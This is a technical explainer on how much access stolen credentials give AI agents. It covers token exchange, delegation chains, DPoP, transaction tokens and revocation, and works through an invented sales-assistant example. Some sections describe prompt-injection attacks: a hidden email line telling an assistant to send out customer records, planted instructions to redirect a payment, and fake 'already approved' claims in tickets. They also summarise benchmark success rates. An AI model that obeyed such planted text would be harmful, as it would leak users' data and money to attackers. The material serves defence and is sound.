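SPIFFE is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is the software most people use to implement it. With SPIRE, the third machine at the invented company would get its credential as follows:

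1. A small helper program on the machine proves to a central server which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider.
2. The assistant starts and asks the helper for an identity. It has no password to give.
3. The helper asks the operating system about the process that is calling, such as which user account it runs under and which container image it came from, and compares the answers with rules that an administrator wrote earlier.
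4. If they match, the assistant receives a certificate with a name such as `spiffe://company.example/sales-assistant/machine-3`. By default it lasts an hour, and the helper renews it automatically.

If the authorization server accepts certificates, the assistant can then identify itself to the server with the certificate instead of a client secret.

*Workload identity federation* does a similar job between platforms. Suppose the assistant runs on AWS and needs data on Google Cloud. An administrator configures Google Cloud to trust a particular AWS identity. The assistant gets a signed proof of that identity from AWS and exchanges it at Google for a short-lived access token, so it never stores a Google key. The large cloud providers all support some version of this, and so does GitHub for the automated jobs that build and release software.

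These methods shorten how long a copied credential works, but they don't change what it gives access to, and an hour can still be long enough to copy every record. An attacker who can run code as the assistant on the third machine can also request a new certificate from the helper whenever the old one expires, because the helper can't distinguish the attacker's code from the assistant's.

The rules for issuing tokens can also be wrong. If an administrator means to accept jobs from one repository but tells the cloud platform to accept any job running on GitHub, anyone with a GitHub account can get a token. This is arguably worse than a leaked secret, since the attacker doesn't have to find a secret first.

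Even so, replacing stored secrets seems worthwhile for most companies. The GitHub search described above would have found no usable keys from them, and they would no longer have keys that can still work years after someone commits them to a public repository. But a company that does only this, and leaves the assistant with access to all 200,000 records, prevents the easiest theft without reducing the largest potential loss.

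### When the machine credential is the safer one to lose

Some machine credentials expose much less than a user's token. Suppose the invented company has a second agent that books meeting rooms. It acts as itself, and its credential lets it read and change only the room calendar. A thief could find out who is meeting where and cause some annoyance by cancelling bookings. Losing an administrator's user-delegated token with the scope "everything" would be far worse.

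The booking agent also has no mailbox, so a thief can't use its credential to collect sign-in links for other services, as attackers did at Composio. Its permissions don't grow when someone is promoted, either.

An intrusion that Microsoft (2026) attributes to a group called Storm-2949 supports the point. The group took over employees' accounts through social engineering and abuse of self-service password reset. It then tried to add its own credential to a service principal, the identity an application uses to sign in. That credential would have kept working after the employees recovered their accounts, but the attempt failed because the group lacked the necessary permissions. The group then took over three more users' accounts in the same way and copied files from the victims' cloud storage.

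How much a stolen credential exposes therefore depends on how much access the program needs to do its job. The booking agent needs one calendar, but the sales assistant needs every customer record as long as it uses its own identity for every user.

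## What does exchanging a user's token for a narrower one change?

If the sales assistant queries the records service under its own identity, it needs access to all 200,000 records. It can instead exchange Priya's token for one that works at the records service, which then treats the query as hers and returns only her customers. A thief who copies the new token can read at most 500 records. The exchange protects much less against an attacker who controls the assistant's machine, because every user's token passes through that machine.

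### One exchange, step by step

Priya signs in to the assistant, and her browser sends it a token with these fields (the values are invented):

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "sales-assistant",
  "sub": "priya",
  "scope": "records.read calendar.read",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "may_act": { "sub": "sales-assistant" }
}
```

The records service would reject this token, because its audience is the assistant. So the assistant sends the authorization server a request in the format that Jones and colleagues standardised, shown here without the usual web encoding:

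```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.company.example
Authorization: Basic (the assistant's client ID and secret)

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=(Priya's token)
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=(the assistant's own token)
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&audience=records-service
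&scope=records.read
```

Priya's token is the subject token. The *actor token*, which is optional, identifies who will be acting. The authorization server then does the following:

1. It checks the assistant's client ID and secret.
2. It validates both tokens.
3. It decides whether the assistant may act for Priya. The `may_act` field in her token names the assistant as a permitted actor. That field is optional too, and a server without it has to rely on its own rules.
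4. It decides what the new token will allow, and for how long.
5. It returns the new token and states that this is a bearer token with the scope `records.read` and a life of 300 seconds.

Decoded, the new token reads:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "records-service",
  "sub": "priya",
  "client_id": "sales-assistant",
  "act": { "sub": "sales-assistant" },
  "scope": "records.read",
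  "iat": 1796468400,
  "exp": 1796468700
}
```

The records service applies Priya's access rules, and the `act` field lets it log that the assistant made the query for her.

When the assistant exchanges Priya's token for a narrower one, the original normally stays valid. There are then two working tokens, and revoking the original does not necessarily revoke the narrower one.

### What makes the new token narrower

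Priya's new token works at one service, can't be used to read her calendar and lasts five minutes. It has these limits only because the assistant asked for one audience and one scope, and the server's operator chose the lifetime. The standard makes both `audience` and `scope` optional in the request and has no rule that the new scope must fit inside the old one.

Two sample exchanges in the standard show how little can change. In both, the new token has exactly the same scope as the subject token. In one, the timestamps give the subject token 50 more seconds and the new token an hour. The samples only illustrate the message format, but a developer who copied that one would get a token that stays valid long after the subject token expires.

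Requesting a token for several services at once can accidentally widen access. Suppose the company used scope names that don't identify a service, such as `read` and `write`, and the assistant needed to read records and write to the calendar. Requesting both scopes for both services in one exchange would request every combination, including permission to write records. Two separate exchanges would avoid this.

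A refresh token can undo the benefit of a short lifetime. Jones and colleagues expect servers not to issue one in a typical exchange, but they allow it where the client needs access after the user's own token has expired, as Priya's overnight job does. A thief who copied the refresh token and could also authenticate as the assistant could keep renewing a token meant to last five minutes.

Adding `act` doesn't reduce anyone's rights either. If the records service ignores the field, the token gives access to the same 500 records with or without it. The field limits access only if the company writes a rule that uses it, for example that Priya may delete a customer herself but not through the assistant.

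### How much narrowing does the standard enforce?

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) makes three criticisms of token exchange. The text of the standard supports some of them more than others.

- Tallam writes that the new token does not natively represent the chain through which someone delegated authority. This is wrong as stated. The standard defines nested `act` fields for this purpose and gives an example with two services. *HDP* (2026), a paper that proposes a separate signed record of who authorised an agent's task, also reads the standard as supporting chains. It would be fair to say that the chain is optional and that services may not use its earlier entries to control access.
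- Tallam also writes that only the requested scope narrows the token. This is too strong, because the audience and the lifetime narrow it as well, and the server can issue a smaller scope than the client requested.
- The last criticism is that a client can receive permissions that an earlier agent in the chain never had. This one is correct. If the assistant passes a token for `records.read` to a scheduling agent, and the scheduling agent asks to exchange it for `records.write`, nothing in the standard obliges the server to refuse.

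In Tallam's alternative, an agent's effective rights are whatever everyone in the chain holds:

*K*\* = *K*₀ ∩ *K*₁ ∩ … ∩ *K*ₙ

*K*₀ is the user's set of permissions, and the other sets belong to the agents in order. Suppose Priya can read and write records and her calendar, the assistant can only read them, and the scheduling agent can read and write calendars. The only permission all three share is to read her calendar, so that is all the scheduling agent can do for her.

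A company can get much the same result with ordinary token exchange. Its authorization server would grant only permissions that appear in the request (*R*), in the subject token's scope (*S*) and in the list that an administrator allowed for that client (*C*):

*S*ₙₑw = *R* ∩ *S* ∩ *C*

If the server applies this rule at every exchange, the scope can never grow. Tallam's criticism is therefore a good reason to check how a server is configured, but a weaker reason to replace token exchange. Unlike this rule, though, Tallam's design lets each permission have its own expiry time.

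### Delegation, impersonation and Microsoft's version

Priya's new token is an example of delegation because it names both her and the assistant. If the assistant had sent no actor token, the server might have left out `act`, and the result would have been impersonation.

The difference between delegation and impersonation matters most after a theft. With delegation, an investigator can search the records service's logs for everything the assistant did and leave out what people did themselves. With impersonation, the investigator may have only `client_id`, which is the same for all agents that share a registration.

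How much a stolen token exposes depends more on its limits than on whether it allows impersonation or delegation. A server can limit an impersonation token to one service, one minute or even one use. Losing such a token would be much safer than losing a delegation token that lasts all day and works with every service.

Microsoft's identity system, Entra, does the same job as the exchange above with its *on-behalf-of flow*, which uses a different request built on an earlier OAuth extension, RFC 7523. The service sends the user's token in a field named `assertion`, adds `requested_token_use=on_behalf_of`, and sends no actor token. The new token has the user as its subject and identifies the calling service only as the client, which makes it closer to impersonation in the standard's terms. It carries only delegated permissions, so a service can't use the flow to turn one person's token into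 access to everyone's mail. Code written for one format won't work unchanged with the other, though people often call both "on-behalf-of".

### Asking the user to approve a named agent

A token exchange relies on existing consent. Priya signed in to the assistant, and she or an administrator may have approved its access, but she sees nothing when the exchange happens. If the assistant then hands part of the work to a scheduling agent, she may not know that agent exists.

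A proposal submitted to the IETF, by Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, would get her approval for a particular agent. It changes the ordinary approval procedure:

1. The agent tries to read Priya's calendar, and the calendar service refuses and states which scope is missing.
2. The assistant's app sends Priya's browser to the authorization server. The request includes a new field, `requested_actor=scheduling-agent`.
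3. The server shows her which app is asking, which agent will act and what it wants to do.
4. If she approves, the server returns an authorization code tied to her, the app and that agent.
5. The app redeems the code together with an actor token from the scheduling agent. The server checks that this is the agent she approved, and issues an access token that names the agent in `act`.

Another agent in the same app can't redeem the code. The procedure also suits an agent that finds it needs more access halfway through a task, but only if the user is there to answer.

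The draft promises explicit consent, but Senarath and Dissanayaka write that the server "MAY" display a consent screen, which in IETF documents makes the screen optional. A server could therefore follow the draft without asking Priya anything.

The company could combine the two methods by using the approval procedure when Priya first lets an agent act for her, then exchanging the resulting token whenever the agent needs to call another service.

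### Three thefts

The effect of a theft depends on which part of the exchange the thief gets.

| What the thief gets | What it allows | Reach at the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| The new token | calling the records service as Priya | 500 records, for up to five minutes |
| Priya's original token | asking the assistant questions as Priya | 500 records and her calendar, for up to an hour |
| The assistant's credential, and control of a machine that users' tokens pass through | exchanging each token as it arrives | 20,000 records on the first day, and possibly far more later |

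The new token follows the overlap rule for user-delegated tokens, but with a smaller scope and usually a shorter lifetime. Five minutes is still long enough for a thief to copy all 500 records. Limiting the token to a single audience helps more than shortening its lifetime, because the thief can't use it anywhere else.

A thief who steals **Priya's original token** can't use it at the records service directly, but can send it to the assistant and ask for a list of her customers. The assistant will carry out the exchange and return the data. The token therefore gives access to whatever the assistant can obtain for Priya, which is more than any single exchanged token allows. If the authorization server doesn't require clients to authenticate, the thief can skip the assistant and request the exchange directly.

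Assuming that the assistant has no access rights of its own, a thief who steals only its credential can do little with it, because the thief has no user's token to exchange. An attacker who controls one of the 10 machines has both the credential and the tokens of the 40 people whose sessions that machine handles, so the attacker can exchange all 40 tokens and read 20,000 records.

The attacker may see more people's tokens over time. If the company assigns its salespeople to machines at random each morning, the chance that a given salesperson has not been assigned to the attacker's machine after *d* working days is 0.9 to the power *d*. After 10 days, the attacker would have seen the tokens of about 260 people, which open 130,000 records. After 22 days, it would be about 360 people and 180,000 records. The total approaches what a machine credential for the whole database would expose, although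 the attacker needs weeks instead of minutes. If the company always sent the same 40 people to the same machine, the total would stay at 20,000.

The `may_act` field doesn't prevent this attack. It stops other programs from exchanging Priya's token, but the attacker is using the assistant's identity, which the field allows.

The exposure is larger still if the authorization server lets a service name a user without presenting that user's token. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), a draft format for passing a user's identity between one company's internal services, allows this. A service that starts a scheduled job has no incoming token, so it can sign its own short statement naming the user, or even send an unsigned one. The token service must still authenticate the calling service and decide whether it may have the token, but the draft leaves the rules for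 that decision to each company. If the company let the assistant name any salesperson this way, a thief with the assistant's credential could name all 400 without waiting for anyone to sign in. The credential would then be about as dangerous as a key for Google's domain-wide delegation.

Overnight jobs are the usual reason to allow this. A company that needs them could give the permission to a separate scheduling service, and let that service act only for people who have set up a job. Someone who stole the credentials of the assistant that faces users all day would then not get this permission.

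### When one agent calls another

Suppose the assistant hands Priya's calendar question to a scheduling agent. The scheduling agent exchanges the token it received, and the server puts the scheduling agent at the front of the chain:

```
{
  "sub": "priya",
  "aud": "calendar-service",
  "scope": "calendar.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "scheduling-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "sales-assistant" }
  }
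}
```

The outermost `act` names the current actor, and the `act` nested inside it names the previous agent. When a tool called by an agent needs to call another service, Kasselman and colleagues recommend a new token exchange instead of forwarding the agent's own token, which they describe as an antipattern.

The server's signature covers the whole token, so nobody can edit the chain afterwards, but it doesn't prove that the events in the chain happened. An anonymous report from February 2026, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, points out that the server validates the subject token and the actor token separately, and the standard doesn't require it to check that both belong to the same task. A compromised agent that works for several people could combine tokens from different tasks, and the server would sign a record of a handover that never took place.

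The report's argument seems sound to me, but it is based on a reading of the standard's text, done with help from two AI models, and the report describes no test against any product. The report also cites a real flaw in Microsoft Entra, CVE-2025-55241, in which a service accepted actor tokens without checking which organisation they came from. That was a different mistake, so it doesn't show that anyone has spliced a chain in practice.

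Jones and colleagues forbid services to base access decisions on earlier actors, but this solves only part of the problem. Splicing can put the wrong agent in the chain's outermost position, which services are allowed to rely on. Even when no access decision depends on the chain, a false chain could lead an investigator to blame the wrong agent.

The report suggests several defences that work with the existing standard. The server can use `may_act` to limit who may exchange each token, reject any exchange that would widen the scope, and keep its own record of handovers to compare with incoming chains. Using `may_act` does not help if the permitted agent is compromised.

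McGuinness's Actor Profile draft addresses a related weakness. An entry such as `scheduling-agent` could mean different agents at different companies, so each entry must also specify whose naming system it comes from. McGuinness recommends that services handling sensitive data check the user and the current actor as a pair. But the draft does not prevent splicing. McGuinness warns that earlier actors are "not independently authenticated by the current issuer", and leaves each company to decide which agents may act for which people.

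*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by adding a signed record of every handover. The authorization server must sign each record, and the agent handing over the work should sign it too. Each handover's scope must be the same as the previous one's or narrower, which is the rule Tallam finds missing from the standard. With both signatures, a compromised server can't invent a handover by itself. A compromised agent can still sign a handover that Priya never wanted, so its signature may not prevent misuse, but it helps an investigator establish which agent was responsible.

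*HDP* also records each step, adding it to a single token as the task proceeds. A service can verify the whole chain without contacting an authorization server, which must be reachable for every ordinary token exchange.

### Transaction tokens inside one company

The records service may consist of several programs, such as a gateway, a search service and a storage service. If the gateway passes Priya's access token to the others, each of them can use it for any query she could make. Passing a transaction token instead limits them to her current query.

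The gateway exchanges Priya's access token for a transaction token at a special token service, and the other programs pass the new token along unchanged. It contains the user and a narrow scope, and it can also contain details of the request that nobody may alter on the way. The sample in Tulshibagwale and colleagues' draft is for a purchase of 100 Microsoft shares, and a thief who copied it could not change the number to 10,000. For Priya's question, the details might limit the query to her customers with contracts ending this month. If 12 customers match and the storage service enforces that limit, a thief could read 12 records instead of 500. The draft lets each service decide what the token permits, so a service that checked only `sub` would still return all 500.

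Several of the draft's rules are stricter than ordinary token exchange:

- The requested scope must not exceed that of the subject token. If the token service cannot establish what the subject token's scope was, it must refuse the request.
- A client may not hand in a refresh token, and the token service may not return one.
- Services outside the company's own trust domain (a group of systems under the same security controls) must reject the token.
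- A service can swap one transaction token for another, but the replacement may not allow more actions or name a different user.

A thief can still repeat the original request until the token expires. The draft calls for lifetimes of minutes or less, and its sample token lasts six minutes. A service could record each token's transaction number and reject repeats, but this is hard when several copies of the service run in parallel without sharing these records.

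Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, extends the format to AI agents without defining a new kind of token.

### Exchanges between companies

An authorization server at one company can't issue access tokens for a service at another. Suppose the invented company stores its contracts in an outside service, where Priya signs in with her company login. She could approve the assistant directly in that service, but the company's *identity provider*, the system that handles her login, would have no record of the connection.

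*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can get an access token from another company in two requests. The agent first exchanges its token at its own company's authorization server for a signed *authorization grant* addressed to the other company's authorization server. It then presents the grant to that server and receives the access token.

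Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, adapt this for companies whose applications share a login system:

1. When Priya signs in, the identity provider gives the assistant a signed statement of who she is.
2. The assistant sends this statement back to the identity provider as a subject token and asks for access to the contract provider.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy and returns a grant that names Priya, the assistant and the contract provider's authorization server.
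4. The contract provider's server applies its own rules and issues an access token.

Priya doesn't have to approve anything at the contract provider, which is convenient. Administrators can also decide in one place which applications may connect. In the Vercel case, an employee clicked "Allow All" for an outside AI product. A central policy could have prevented that connection, but only if Vercel had also stopped employees from approving apps themselves.

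The disadvantage is that an administrator's mistake now affects all 400 salespeople. If the policy lets the assistant connect to the contract provider with a broad scope, it may do so for every one of them, and none will see a screen that might lead them to question it. The scope is again an optional field in the grant, although the contract provider can always issue a token with less access than the grant allows.

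### Which of these are finished

Token exchange is a published standard. The other IETF documents are still drafts, which expire after six months unless a new version replaces them.

| Draft | What it adds | Version and status |
|---|---|---|
| Schwenkschuster and colleagues | access across companies | version 17, July 2026; awaiting publication as a standard in August |
| Tulshibagwale and colleagues | transaction tokens | version 11, July 2026; the working group has agreed on it and planned to submit it for final review in December |
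| Parecki and colleagues | access across companies through a shared login system | version 04, May 2026; adopted by the working group, due to expire on 22 November |
| Liu and colleagues | signed records of each handover | version 00, June 2026; individual proposal, expires on 8 December |
| Raut | transaction tokens for agents | May 2026; individual proposal, due to expire on 23 November |
| McGuinness | consistent naming of actors | version 00, April 2026; individual proposal, due to expire on 1 November |
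| Senarath and Dissanayaka | the user's approval of a named agent | version 02, August 2025; individual proposal, expired on 27 February 2026 |

The proposals for signed handovers and for approval of a named agent are both individual proposals, which have no formal backing from the IETF and may change or be abandoned. A company that builds on either may have to rewrite that part later. Without depending on any draft, the company can keep its own record of handovers at the authorization server, as the splicing report suggests, and refuse any exchange that would widen the scope.

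## How do the three designs compare when a credential is stolen or an agent is misled?

How much a thief gets depends on how many records the credential can reach and on how long the thief has to copy them. For reading data, the exposure is

*E* = min(*R*, *r* × *t*)

where *R* is the number of records the credential can reach, *r* is the number the thief copies per minute, and *t* is the number of minutes the credential stays usable. The thief stops when nothing is left to copy or when the credential stops working, whichever comes first.

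### Reach, speed and time

Suppose a thief at the invented company copies 1,000 records a minute and gets each token as soon as the server issues it. (A token stolen at a random moment has on average half its life left, so these are worst cases.)

| Stolen credential | Records in reach (*R*) | Minutes usable (*t*) | Time needed to copy everything | Records exposed (*E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's user-delegated token | 500 | 60 | 30 seconds | 500 |
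| The assistant's machine token | 200,000 | 60 | 200 minutes | 60,000 |
| The same machine token, stopped early | 200,000 | 10 | 200 minutes | 10,000 |
| An exchanged token with Priya's full rights | 500 | 5 | 30 seconds | 500 |
| An exchanged token limited to one task's records | 20 | 5 | about 1 second | 20 |
| The 40 users' tokens on one machine | 20,000 | 60 | 20 minutes | 20,000 |

Shortening the life of Priya's token from 60 minutes to 5 protects no records, because the thief has all 500 after half a minute. Limiting the token to the 20 records her task needs cuts the loss by 96%.

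With the machine token, by contrast, the thief needs more than three hours to copy everything, so each minute the company cuts from the token's life keeps 1,000 records from being copied. A shorter life therefore helps when a credential reaches many records and copying them is slow, but when it reaches only a few, the company has to narrow its permissions instead.

If the thief also has the client secret, *t* runs until somebody replaces the secret, and after 200 minutes the thief has all 200,000 records.

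The results also depend on *r*, and 1,000 a minute is slow for a service that returns 2,000 records per request, as Salesforce does. The company can lower *r* with a rate limit, but this works much better for a user's token than for a shared one. Suppose a busy salesperson needs 50 records a minute. With that limit on Priya's token, a thief who has it for five minutes gets 250 records instead of 500. The assistant's machine credential has to serve all 400 salespeople, so its limit must be at least 20,000 a minute. At that speed a thief copies the whole database in 10 minutes, so stopping the token then protects no records.

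Per-token limits also give less protection against someone who holds many tokens. If the records service allows 1,000 records a minute per token, a thief using 40 tokens in parallel can retrieve 20,000 records in half a minute, instead of the 20 minutes it would take with one.

### What the formula leaves out

*E* counts only records read, so it leaves out damage such as deletion, which may take a thief very little time. In the Storm-3168 attack, the destructive part took about seven minutes. *E* also weights all records equally, though 20 customers' bank details may matter more than 60,000 office phone numbers.

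To compare reads with other actions, researchers usually assign weights, which vary widely because they depend on judgement. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts a reversible read or draft as 1 and an irreversible action that affects other people or money as 27. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) gives the least risky permissions a weight of 1 and the riskiest a weight of 3.

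*R* can also grow during the theft. The thief may find passwords in the copied data, as the Drift attacker did, or a permitted call may create new access. For example, an agent allowed to start a cloud machine may get one that can read a single folder or one with the rights of a much more powerful service account, and the request can look the same either way. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose holding each new machine, account or credential in quarantine until a separate program has checked what it can actually do.

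### Tying a token to a key

The figures above assume bearer tokens. The company could instead tie each token to a private key, which makes it sender-constrained. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, standardised one way to do this:

1. The assistant creates a pair of keys, one private and one public.
2. When it asks for an access token, it includes a short signed message, called a proof, that contains the public key.
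3. The authorization server issues a token tied to that public key.
4. The assistant signs a new proof for every request to the records service and sends it along with the token.
5. The records service checks the signature, and checks that the key in the proof is the one the token is tied to.

The signed part of a proof for Priya's question might read:

```
{
  "jti": "c81f0a52",
  "htm": "GET",
  "htu": "https://records.company.example/customers",
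  "iat": 1796468460,
  "ath": "(a hash of the access token)",
  "nonce": "(a value chosen by the records service)"
}
```

A thief who finds a token and a recent proof in a log file may be able to send both again. The proof includes the request's method and address but not the search terms after the address or the request body, so a thief could reuse it for a different search. Fett and colleagues therefore require servers to accept a proof only for a limited time, preferably seconds or minutes. A server can also record each proof's `jti` and refuse repeats.

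The other common method uses *mutual TLS*, a form of the protocol that encrypts web connections in which the client presents a certificate as well as the server. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, describes how the authorization server ties the token to the assistant's certificate, usually by putting a hash of the certificate in the token. The records service rejects a request if the certificate on the connection doesn't match that hash.

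Mutual TLS suits programs on servers, particularly if the company already gives each machine a certificate. It is harder to use where a proxy ends the encrypted connection and opens a new one, because the records service then receives the proxy's certificate instead of the assistant's. DPoP proofs travel inside the request, so they can pass through the proxy. With mutual TLS, the assistant also needs new tokens when it renews its certificate, because the old ones no longer match.

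Neither method stops an attacker who controls the assistant's machine and can use its key. At 1,000 records a minute, the attacker could copy the records of all 40 users in 20 minutes.

The attacker can also sign proofs dated in the future and use them after losing access to the machine. The `nonce` prevents this because the attacker can't predict which value the service will require later. The `nonce` is optional, but Fett and colleagues advise servers not to issue long-lived tokens without it.

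DPoP also leaves a gap with refresh tokens, because it ties them to a key only for clients that have no credentials of their own. The assistant has a client secret, which is supposed to protect its refresh tokens instead. A thief who copies both the secret and a refresh token can request a new access token tied to the thief's own key. The company can close this gap by having the assistant identify itself with a private key held in hardware, for example through mutual TLS.

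### When nobody steals anything

Suppose the company lets the assistant read and send Priya's email. A customer's message contains a line in white text telling the assistant to send Priya's customer list to an outside address. The language model treats the line as an instruction and follows it. This is called *prompt injection*.

A misled assistant makes the request from its own machine, with a valid token and a correctly signed proof, so binding doesn't help. A short token lifetime doesn't help either, because the assistant renews its tokens as usual.

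With a user-delegated or exchanged token, a misled assistant can reach Priya's 500 records. With a machine credential, its reach depends on what adds the filter `owner = priya`. If ordinary code adds it to every query after the model has finished, the model can't remove it, and the assistant can again reach only those 500 records. If the model writes the whole query, an injected line can make it leave the filter out, and the assistant can reach 200,000 records. A carefully built assistant with a machine credential may therefore be no worse than the other designs against prompt injection, though it is far worse against theft.

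The attack also depends on sending the records out after reading them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it anywhere. If the assistant could show its answers only to Priya, the injected line would expose her customers' records to no one else.

Relying on the model to notice the trick is risky. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, gave agents 122 tools on 10 servers, with real privileges over cloud systems, databases and personal data. They hid malicious instructions in the material the agents read and added no defences. The attacks succeeded in 84.8% of cases, averaged over four models. They succeeded less often against agents that wrote a plan before starting (79%) than against those that decided step by step (91%).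 The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, are about a year old or older, and the attacks were carefully written, so the average is a weak guide to how often an ordinary email would succeed today.

Narrower permissions, checks on each action, and approval by a person still limit the harm. They also limit what a thief can do, provided that the service, rather than the agent, enforces them.

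### Fitting permissions to the task

Programs usually have far more access than they use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which a company can narrow an agent's access: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, what the agent may ask the tool to do, how much data the tool returns, and how much access a second agent inherits. An OAuth scope such as `records.read` usually controls only which tools the agent can see.

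Noyan tested how much a company gains by setting permissions for each task instead of each job. The test used 600 invented office tasks at a fictional company with six departments. Each task had a label listing which of 15 possible permissions it needed. A small language model read each task's description and predicted which permissions to grant. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of total access, weighted by risk. Adding limits for each task raised this to 84.4%.

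The model withheld at least one necessary permission from 21 of the 100 tasks held back for testing. Noyan had decided beforehand that a rate above 10% would be too high for a company to enforce the model's restrictions, so the system failed that standard. The 84.4% also includes permissions that the model removed by mistake. An attacker who can alter the task description can get the model to grant more permissions.

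Even a well-chosen set of tools may be too broad. *Ajar*, by Sharma and colleagues, measures this using AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks in banking, travel and office work. In one task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and update the rent payment. The agent should change standing order 7 to the new amount, but an attacker has planted text in the notice telling it to redirect standing order 6 to the attacker's account. Both actions use the same tool, so a permission that names only the tool allows both.

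Across 97 tasks, Sharma and colleagues checked which of 609 planted attacks each kind of limit would permit:

- With no limits, all 609 could go ahead.
- With a list of the tools each task needs, 99 could.
- With limits on the exact values as well, such as the account and the amount, 1 could.

They took the exact values from the benchmark's own answer key, which no real company has. The result shows how much is possible in principle. They also tested five real defences, here with Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions:

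| Defence | How it decides | Attacks it would permit | Tasks finished without it | Tasks finished with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | tracks where each value came from | 16 of 609 | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Permission Assistant | predicts a yes or no for each action | 25 of 609 | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| Progent | writes rules for the task and updates them as it proceeds | 34 of 609 | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | writes one set of rules at the start | 46 of 609 | 85.6% | 50.5% |
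| Claude Code's Auto mode | has the model judge each action | 74 of 581 | 92.4% | 89.0% |

Blocking more attacks did not always mean completing fewer tasks. Progent would have blocked 94% of the attacks with no overall loss of completed tasks, while AC4A would have permitted more attacks and lowered the task completion rate by 35 percentage points. These figures count the attacks a defence would permit, which happen only if the model obeys the planted text. AgentDojo is older than these defences, so its attacks weren't written to get around them, and a determined attacker might do better.

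### Checks and approval for each action

A company can't simply remove an agent's permission to take a risky action if that action is sometimes necessary. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with agents that help run computer networks. The agents read trouble tickets and logs, some of which contained false claims such as "the manager has already approved this change". Three small open models each faced 80 such scenarios, for a total of 240 attacks.

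| Defence | Attacks that led to an unsafe action | Legitimate changes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | not reported here |
| A second call to the model, to judge the first | 10% | not reported here |
| Blocking the tool that changes settings | 5% | none |
| Checking each change against the approval record | 0 of 240 | all |

Blocking the tool outright also stopped every change that a manager really had approved. The check against the approval record let those changes through, because it compared the device, the setting and the time window with a record that the attacker couldn't edit. Shayoni and colleagues assume that the record is safe, and the check fails if an attacker can write to it.

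For the same reason, the company shouldn't count a click in the assistant's window as approval. An attacker who controls the machine could fake it. Kasselman and colleagues require the agent to wait for a grant from the authorization server before acting on any approval a user gives there.

Nobody files an approval record when Priya asks a question, so a service would need something else to check her assistant's requests against. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the question itself. Every service involved receives the user's exact words and uses a language model to work out which requests to expect. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay a quarter of one bank's balance from an account at another. If the balance is $400, the second bank accepts a payment of $100 but questions one of $101. The first bank signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't change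 it before it reaches the second.

In the tests, the services stopped all 634 requests that did not belong to the task. When the user's wording was complete, all 100 legitimate tasks ran without interruption. With the original, vaguer wording, 71 ran uninterrupted and 29 needed the user to confirm something. For Priya's question, such a check could limit both a thief and a misled assistant to the 20 or so records that match. But every service would have to run a language model and agree on the signed format, which is a lot to ask of an outside supplier.

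Asking the user about every request would require building less, but it would soon become tiresome. Of those 100 tasks, 44 took at least three requests and 26 took at least five, and the user had never seen many of the values involved. The company would do better to prompt the user only for actions such as emailing customer data to an outside address, which Priya's question about contracts never requires.

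## How does a revocation take effect, and how long does it take?

Suppose an administrator at the invented company learns at 2 p.m. that a stranger has copied Priya's access token, and revokes it at the authorization server. The records service may still accept the token until 3 p.m., because the revocation changes a record at the authorization server that the records service may never check.

Whether the records service detects a revocation usually depends on the token's format. A JWT is *self-contained*, so the records service checks it locally, and a revocation changes nothing in it. An *opaque* token is a string that means nothing by itself, so the records service has to check it with the authorization server.

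### Asking the authorization server

Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, standardised how a resource server asks. The records service sends the token to the authorization server, along with its own credentials:

```
POST /introspect HTTP/1.1
Host: login.company.example
Authorization: Basic (the records service's ID and secret)

token=(Priya's token)
```

Before the revocation, the answer might be:

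```
{
  "active": true,
  "sub": "priya",
  "scope": "records.read",
  "exp": 1796482800
}
```

After revocation, the response is just `{"active": false}`. The records service has to identify itself because otherwise an attacker could submit guesses until one was a working token.

Introspection also works for JWTs, so the company can keep its token format. But it adds a request to the authorization server each time the assistant queries the records service. To reduce the load, the records service may store each answer for a while, but it will then accept a revoked token until the stored answer expires. Richer lets each company choose how long to store answers, as long as the period doesn't extend past the token's expiry time, and suggests that highly sensitive services store none.

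### Ways to end access

The simplest way to end access is to wait for the token to expire. This works only if the thief can't get another one, so somebody must still revoke any refresh token or client secret the thief holds.

A client can also ask the authorization server to revoke a token. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, designed this request mainly for users who log out or uninstall an app, and they write that it is not in general meant as a countermeasure against theft. The assistant sends the token and its own credentials, and the server checks that it issued the token to the assistant before cancelling it. What else stops working depends on the kind of token:

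- If the assistant revokes a refresh token, the server *should* also cancel every access token from the same grant, provided it can revoke access tokens at all.
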